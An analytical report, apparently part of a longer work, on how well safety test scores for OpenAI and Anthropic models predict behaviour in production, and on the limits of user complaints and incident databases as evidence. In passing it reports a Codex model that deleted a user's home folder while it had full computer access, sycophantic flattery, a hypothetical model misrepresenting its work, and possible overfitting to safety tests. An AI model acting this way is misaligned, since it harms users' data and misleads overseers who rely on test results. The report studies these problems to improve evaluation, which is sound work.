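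Across the eight categories, GPT-5.1 failed 1.8 times as often as GPT-5.2 in the replays, where both models continued GPT-5.1's conversations. On the test, the ratio was 1.7 with the April scores and 1.9 with the launch scores. The self-harm category raises the replay average but is based on very few responses. Without it, the ratio is 1.5 in the replays and 1.6 on the test with the April scores. This is the best evidence that the test did not greatly overstate the model's improvement. The replays are an imperfect simulation, but they used ordinary conversations instead of the test prompts.

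Hate is the main exception. On the same conversations, its rate fell only from 37.9 to 27.6 per 100,000, a factor of 1.4. Even with the April scores, the test improved 1.9 times as much, though the interval runs from just under 1 to 3.7. If OpenAI did overfit to any category, it was most likely hate.

Production rates also varied from week to week under a single model. Williams and colleagues found that, across GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, this weekly variation in the median category was larger than the change from one model to the next. In the quarter of categories with the most variation, the largest changes tended to come with a new model.

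The measurement periods were not well matched either. GPT-5's production data cover 14 weeks, GPT-5.1's cover four and GPT-5.4's cover two. GPT-5.2's cover December 11 to January 31, which includes the winter holidays. If weekly rates typically differed from their long-run average by a factor of 1.5, and each week varied independently, a four-week average would still be off by about 20%, compared with a sampling error of about 11% for GPT-5.1's hate rate, which is based on roughly 76 responses.

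Only one of the category gaps remains after both making this allowance and using launch scores. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, hate rose more in production than on the test, as we would expect if the newer model were overfitted to the test. But when both models continued GPT-5's conversations, hate rose by a factor of only 1.7, close to the 1.4 on the test, so differences in the conversations explain most of this gap too.

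### Safeguards and grading errors

OpenAI runs Challenging Prompts on the model alone, but ChatGPT users get it with additional safeguards. If a safeguard blocks the same share of failures from both models, it lowers the production rates but leaves the proportional improvement unchanged. Safeguards can therefore create a gap between the improvement on the gate and the improvement in production only if they change between models.

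OpenAI added safeguards to ChatGPT to counter GPT-5.2 Instant's greater willingness to write sexual text. If these safeguards affected the Thinking version at all, they should have lowered its production rate for sexual content, so they don't explain why it rose. For hate, a new safeguard could have contributed to the fall in the production rate, in which case the model itself improved less than the production figures suggest.

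Grading errors alone can cause a large change in test scores. GPT-5.5's failure rate on hate was 13.2%, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that requests to translate text containing disallowed content had caused the poor score. Translating such text does not violate its policies, so the apparent doubling of failures did not reflect worse behavior. If a difficult test contains many such requests, the same error will affect it far more than ordinary traffic.

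A constant number of false alarms in production would make both rises and falls look smaller than they are. That would fit the pattern in the averages, but it cannot fully explain the gap for hate. For production to match the March test scores, about 15 of every 100,000 responses would have to be false alarms, which is more than GPT-5's entire measured rate of 11.4 per 100,000. False alarms could explain the whole gap only if their number varied from model to model.

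### What a firmer estimate would need

OpenAI could remove much of the uncertainty by running saved copies of all four models on one fixed version of the test with one grader. It would also need to publish the number of prompts and how often each pair of models disagreed. OpenAI already uses these disagreements to decide whether a change is statistically significant. Its card for GPT-5.5 Instant cites an exact McNemar test, which takes only the prompts that one model passed and the other failed, and checks whether they favor one model more often than chance would explain.

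These steps would give a reliable test score, but detecting overfitting also requires new failures, split at random into a visible half and a hidden half. OpenAI could take them from a third model, so that neither of the compared models starts at a disadvantage. OpenAI would also have to disclose whether the training data had included the original prompts or examples written to resemble them.

The hidden half would have to be large to reveal overfitting. Suppose hate failures fell from 18% to 7% on the visible prompts and from 18% to 10% on the hidden ones, an overfitting gap of three percentage points. OpenAI would need about 3,900 independent prompts in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, or fewer if the models tended to fail on the same prompts. The categories whose sizes we can infer from published scores contain between about 50 and 300 prompts each.

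To learn how much of the improvement reached users, OpenAI would also need a randomized A/B test in which both models had the same safeguards.

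## User complaints and incident reports

Users see far more of a model's responses than any grader does, and some complain about bad ones. Their complaints can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, and user feedback helped OpenAI recognize the GPT-4o problem within days. But complaints are hard to turn into a failure rate, because whether someone complains depends on the user as well as the model.

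### What a complaint rate measures

A failure leads to a complaint only if the user notices it and then takes the trouble to report it:

complaint rate = production rate × chance that the user notices × chance that a user who notices reports it

Suppose a model misrepresents its work in 200 of every 100,000 responses. Users notice 10% of these failures and report 5% of the ones they notice, so the developer receives one complaint per 100,000 responses. Then a newspaper runs a story about the problem, and users start reporting 15% of the failures they notice. Complaints triple to three per 100,000, although the model behaves as it did before. If an update had halved the failure rate in the same week, complaints would still have risen by half, to 1.5 per 100,000.

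Publicity can also lead people to look harder for failures, or to complain about responses that were fine. The formula leaves out these mistaken complaints, so the actual complaint rate can rise more than the formula predicts, even if the model hasn't changed.

Complaint counts also need a measure of exposure, meaning how much people used the model. Suppose a developer receives 120 complaints from 40 million responses in the month before an update, and 210 from 60 million in the month after. The count rises by 75%, but the rate rises by only 17%, from 3.0 to 3.5 per million responses. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates is 0.93 to 1.46, so chance could explain the higher rate. The true uncertainty is larger if some people complain repeatedly or copy a complaint they saw online.

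Some failures produce far more complaints than others. In July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the company had investigated "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files (quoted in Willison, 2026). In most cases, the user had given Codex full access to the computer without the usual protections. The model had tried to redefine the setting for the user's home folder so that it could use a temporary one, then deleted the home folder by mistake. Almost anyone would notice that, and a handful of reports was enough for OpenAI to work out the circumstances in which it happened. But nobody can calculate a failure rate from those reports without knowing how many people used Codex this way.

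Complaints are especially likely to miss flattery, because the users best placed to report it may enjoy it. After the GPT-4o sycophancy episode, OpenAI wrote that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can sometimes favor more agreeable answers. A more sycophantic model could even receive fewer complaints overall, because it disagrees with users less often.

Complaint counts can greatly distort how common different failures appear. Suppose a model wrongly deletes files in 1 of every 100,000 responses and flatters users in 300. Suppose also that users notice 95% of the deletions and report 30% of those they notice, but notice only 5% of the flattery and report 1% of what they notice. File deletion would then produce about twice as many complaints as flattery, despite being 300 times rarer.

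### Complaints that Anthropic's tests did not explain

Anthropic has twice published detailed accounts of complaints that its own tests at first failed to explain. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers August and September 2025. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers March and April 2026 and mainly concerns Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Both sets of complaints were about the quality of Claude's work rather than flattery or deception, but a behavioral gate could miss failures for the same reasons.

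| Fault | Began | Fixed or reversed | Source of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4–18 | Infrastructure |
| Stray characters and syntax errors | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | Infrastructure |
| Most probable token sometimes dropped | August 25–26, 2025 | September 4–12 | Infrastructure |
| Less reasoning by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | Product decision |
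| Earlier reasoning repeatedly deleted | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | Software bug |
| Instruction to write less | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | System prompt |

The longest-lasting fault of 2025 sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

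In its status notice, Anthropic said the fault affected "a small percentage" of requests (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*). According to the postmortem, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Both statements can be true, because people make many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who made 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of being affected at least once. In practice, follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the fault affected some users much more than the average rate suggests.

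Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month. Negative reports then spiked on August 29, the day of the server change, and Anthropic did not immediately connect the two. The timing of the complaints was informative, but two other faults had begun a few days earlier, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms.

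Anthropic says its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A model that made an error and then corrected it would get full marks on a coding test that checks only the finished program, but a user would see the error and wait for the correction. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

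The fault that dropped the most probable token was especially hard to reproduce, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. User complaints sometimes provided the missing evidence. After confirming the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5, Anthropic noticed user reports about Claude Opus 3 that were consistent with it and reversed the change there too.

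Anthropic attributes the 2025 failures entirely to infrastructure, so overfitting does not explain them. Even a perfect test of the model before release would have missed them, because they arose later in the systems that delivered the model to users. Anthropic's monitoring also had a coverage gap, which the company promised to close by running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

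### What a broader test found in 2026

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that symptoms varied widely depending on when people used Claude Code and which features they relied on. Anthropic began investigating in early March 2026, but at first it could not reproduce the problems through its staff's own use or its evaluations.

The tests did detect a loss from one of the three changes. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because long delays were making the program appear frozen. In its tests, the lower setting did slightly worse but was much faster on most tasks, and Anthropic judged the speed worth the loss. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the decision after more complaints. The tests had measured the loss but couldn't show how much users would mind it, which is a different problem from overfitting or a coverage gap.

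The March 26 bug is better described as a coverage gap. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, to save time. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every subsequent turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change passed code reviews, automated tests and use by staff. The bug appeared only in idle sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic believes it also caused separate complaints about usage limits running out too quickly. A developer who sorted complaints by symptom would have put those in a different category from complaints about forgetfulness.

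The third change comes closest to a case of release tests missing a real drop in performance. Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, unless the task needed more. After several weeks of testing showed no regressions in the evaluations it had chosen, Anthropic released the instruction with Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16. While investigating the complaints, it removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, using a wider range of tests than before the release. On one of these tests, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 3% lower because of the instruction, and Anthropic removed it in its April 20 release.

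The most likely explanation is again a coverage gap, since none of the original evaluations detected the drop. Overfitting is possible if Anthropic kept rewording the prompt until their results looked good, but it does not report doing this.

Chance is harder to rule out because Anthropic does not give the number of tasks, evaluations or prompt lines involved. On an evaluation with 500 independent tasks and a 70% pass rate, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.9 points. Testing many prompt lines on many evaluations would probably produce some three-point drops even if no line had any effect. The drop appeared in both models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but this is weaker evidence if both attempted the same tasks.

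### A rise in complaints with no single cause

Investigating an increase in complaints does not always reveal a large fault. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes an investigation into growing reports that Codex had become worse around the launch of GPT-5-Codex on September 15, 2025. OpenAI had seen no immediate sign of this in its own use or its main product metrics. Several engineers investigated full time for a week and found no single problem that would explain a consistent decline.

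OpenAI did find smaller problems with Codex. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI stopped using it. A bug also made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Evaluations showed that neither web search nor two months of prompt changes had made Codex worse.

Changes in how people used Codex may explain some of the complaints. More sessions were relying on compaction, in which the model summarizes a long conversation and starts again from the summary. OpenAI's evaluations confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session increased. Users were also connecting Codex to more external tools. Such a distribution shift could mean that people were right about getting worse results, even if the model would have done as well as before on the same tasks. More people were also using Codex, and using it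 more often, which would have increased the number of complaints even at a constant complaint rate.

The Codex investigation changed how often people reported problems. The day after announcing it, OpenAI released an improved feedback command and encouraged people to use it. The company was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day. The new reports were valuable because engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that had handled it. But the number of reports would probably have been higher after that week than before it even if Codex had not changed.

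### Tests built from errors that users flagged

Developers can also turn complaints into test cases. OpenAI's recent factuality evaluations include ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing errors. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 Instant, it reported results on these conversations and on two other sets of prompts, one representing production conversations that depend heavily on facts and the other consisting of difficult medical, legal and financial questions.

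In August 2026, OpenAI used the same three sets to compare two updated models with GPT-5.5 Instant. GPT-5.6 Sol reduced factual error rates by roughly 60% on all three. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna reduced them by over 60% on the high-stakes questions but by only about 30% on the other two sets. The high-stakes result alone would have made the two models look equally improved.

Flagged conversations are a biased sample of errors, because users can flag only the errors they recognize. Someone who knows a subject may spot a wrong date immediately, but a false claim about a drug may go unreported because it is plausible, which also makes it dangerous. A model could therefore improve a great deal on the flagged set while making just as many errors that users believe.

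Testing a model on conversations where it has already failed also makes it look worse than it is, because of regression to the mean. OpenAI says only that the flags came from users of "prior models", so it's unclear how much this affects GPT-5.5 Instant. The August results are mildly reassuring because both new models improved about as much on flagged conversations as on the fact-heavy ones, which were not chosen based on user complaints.

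For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports how often the model makes any factual error in flagged conversations and how often it repeats the specific error the user flagged. The second measure could strongly favor a new model. Suppose the old model, rerun on 100 flagged conversations, makes some error in 60 and repeats the flagged error in 40. A new model also makes an error in 60, but repeats the flagged one in only 10 because its errors are different. Repeated errors would have fallen by 75% without any improvement in overall accuracy. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, which is stronger evidence of improvement than a fall in repeated errors alone.

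As with Challenging Prompts, error rates on these tests are much higher than in production.

### Public incident databases

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database gather accounts of harm involving AI, largely from news reports. A single well-documented case can alert a developer to a kind of failure that its release gate doesn't cover. These collections are much weaker evidence about whether a particular update made a model better or worse.

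Incidents are hard to count. Ten articles about one conversation can look like ten failures unless someone matches them up, and a single entry can cover many failures with different causes. For example, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry in the company's public log of service problems, puts several separate faults under one heading. A count of log entries would treat them as one incident, although they affected many conversations.

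News coverage also follows public interest. Newspapers are likely to report a death or a bizarre conversation with a famous chatbot, but not mildly bad advice, even if it is thousands of times more common. Once a story becomes prominent, reporters look for similar cases and more people come forward, much as users' reporting tripled in the invented example.

When incidents are reported late, they can be attributed to the wrong model. Willison linked to Anthropic's notice about Sonnet 4 on September 9, 2025, five weeks after the first fault began. InfoQ reported on the Claude Code faults in May 2026, after Anthropic had fixed all of them. Two of the three began in March, before the April release of Opus 4.7, but a database that dated them by news coverage would place them after the release. Someone comparing incidents before and after that release could then blame the new model for faults that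 had affected only its predecessors.

Incident databases usually lack a measure of exposure, since companies rarely publish how many responses each version of a model has produced. The incident counts are also small. If a database listed four incidents in the three months before an update and nine in the three months after, the 95% interval for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one would run from about 0.7 to 7, even if usage had stayed the same and every incident had been recorded correctly.

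### Using complaints to check a gate

Complaints are most useful when the developer decides before release how to compare them with gate results. The developer should pair each category of complaint with a gate metric that is expected to change with it. For example, complaints that the model "agrees with everything" might be paired with the failure rate on a sycophancy test, and complaints about forgetfulness with a test of long, interrupted sessions. A category with no matching metric may indicate a gap in the gate's coverage. Some complaints will need more than one metric, since forgetfulness and usage limits running out quickly shared a cause in Claude Code.

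The developer should then compare complaints per 100,000 responses before and after the release, and record anything that could affect reporting, such as a new feedback button or a prominent news story. If complaints about unrelated subjects, such as slow responses and billing, rise as much as complaints about flattery, people are probably reporting more of everything. This check fails when the publicity is specifically about flattery. Randomly assigning users to the old and new models works better, because both groups see the same news and the same feedback button. Complaint rates could still differ because the new model's failures are easier or harder to notice.

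If the gate pass rate and user complaints both rise or both fall after an update, the developer should grade a random sample of live responses from both models. In the earlier example, where an update halved failures from 200 to 100 per 100,000 responses, the developer would need about 23,500 responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The sample would also show that users reported 0.5% of failures before the update (1 complaint per 200 failures) and 1.5% after it (1.5 complaints per 100 failures). Complaints rose because the reporting rate tripled, even though failures fell, as the gate results had indicated.

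If live failures really have increased, rerunning the gate tests through the finished product helps locate the cause. If the product scores lower than the model alone, the likely cause is the infrastructure, the system prompt or other product software. If the product still scores well, the developer should suspect a coverage gap, distribution shift or overfitting, and test the model on fresh prompts.

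Complaints can't resolve every disagreement between offline tests and online experiments. With the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, as with GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI saw failures rise in an offline self-harm test but not in its online experiments. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.9% of messages in the offline test broke OpenAI's policies, up from 3.3% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. A steady complaint rate would add little reassurance, because a person in crisis is unlikely to file a report.
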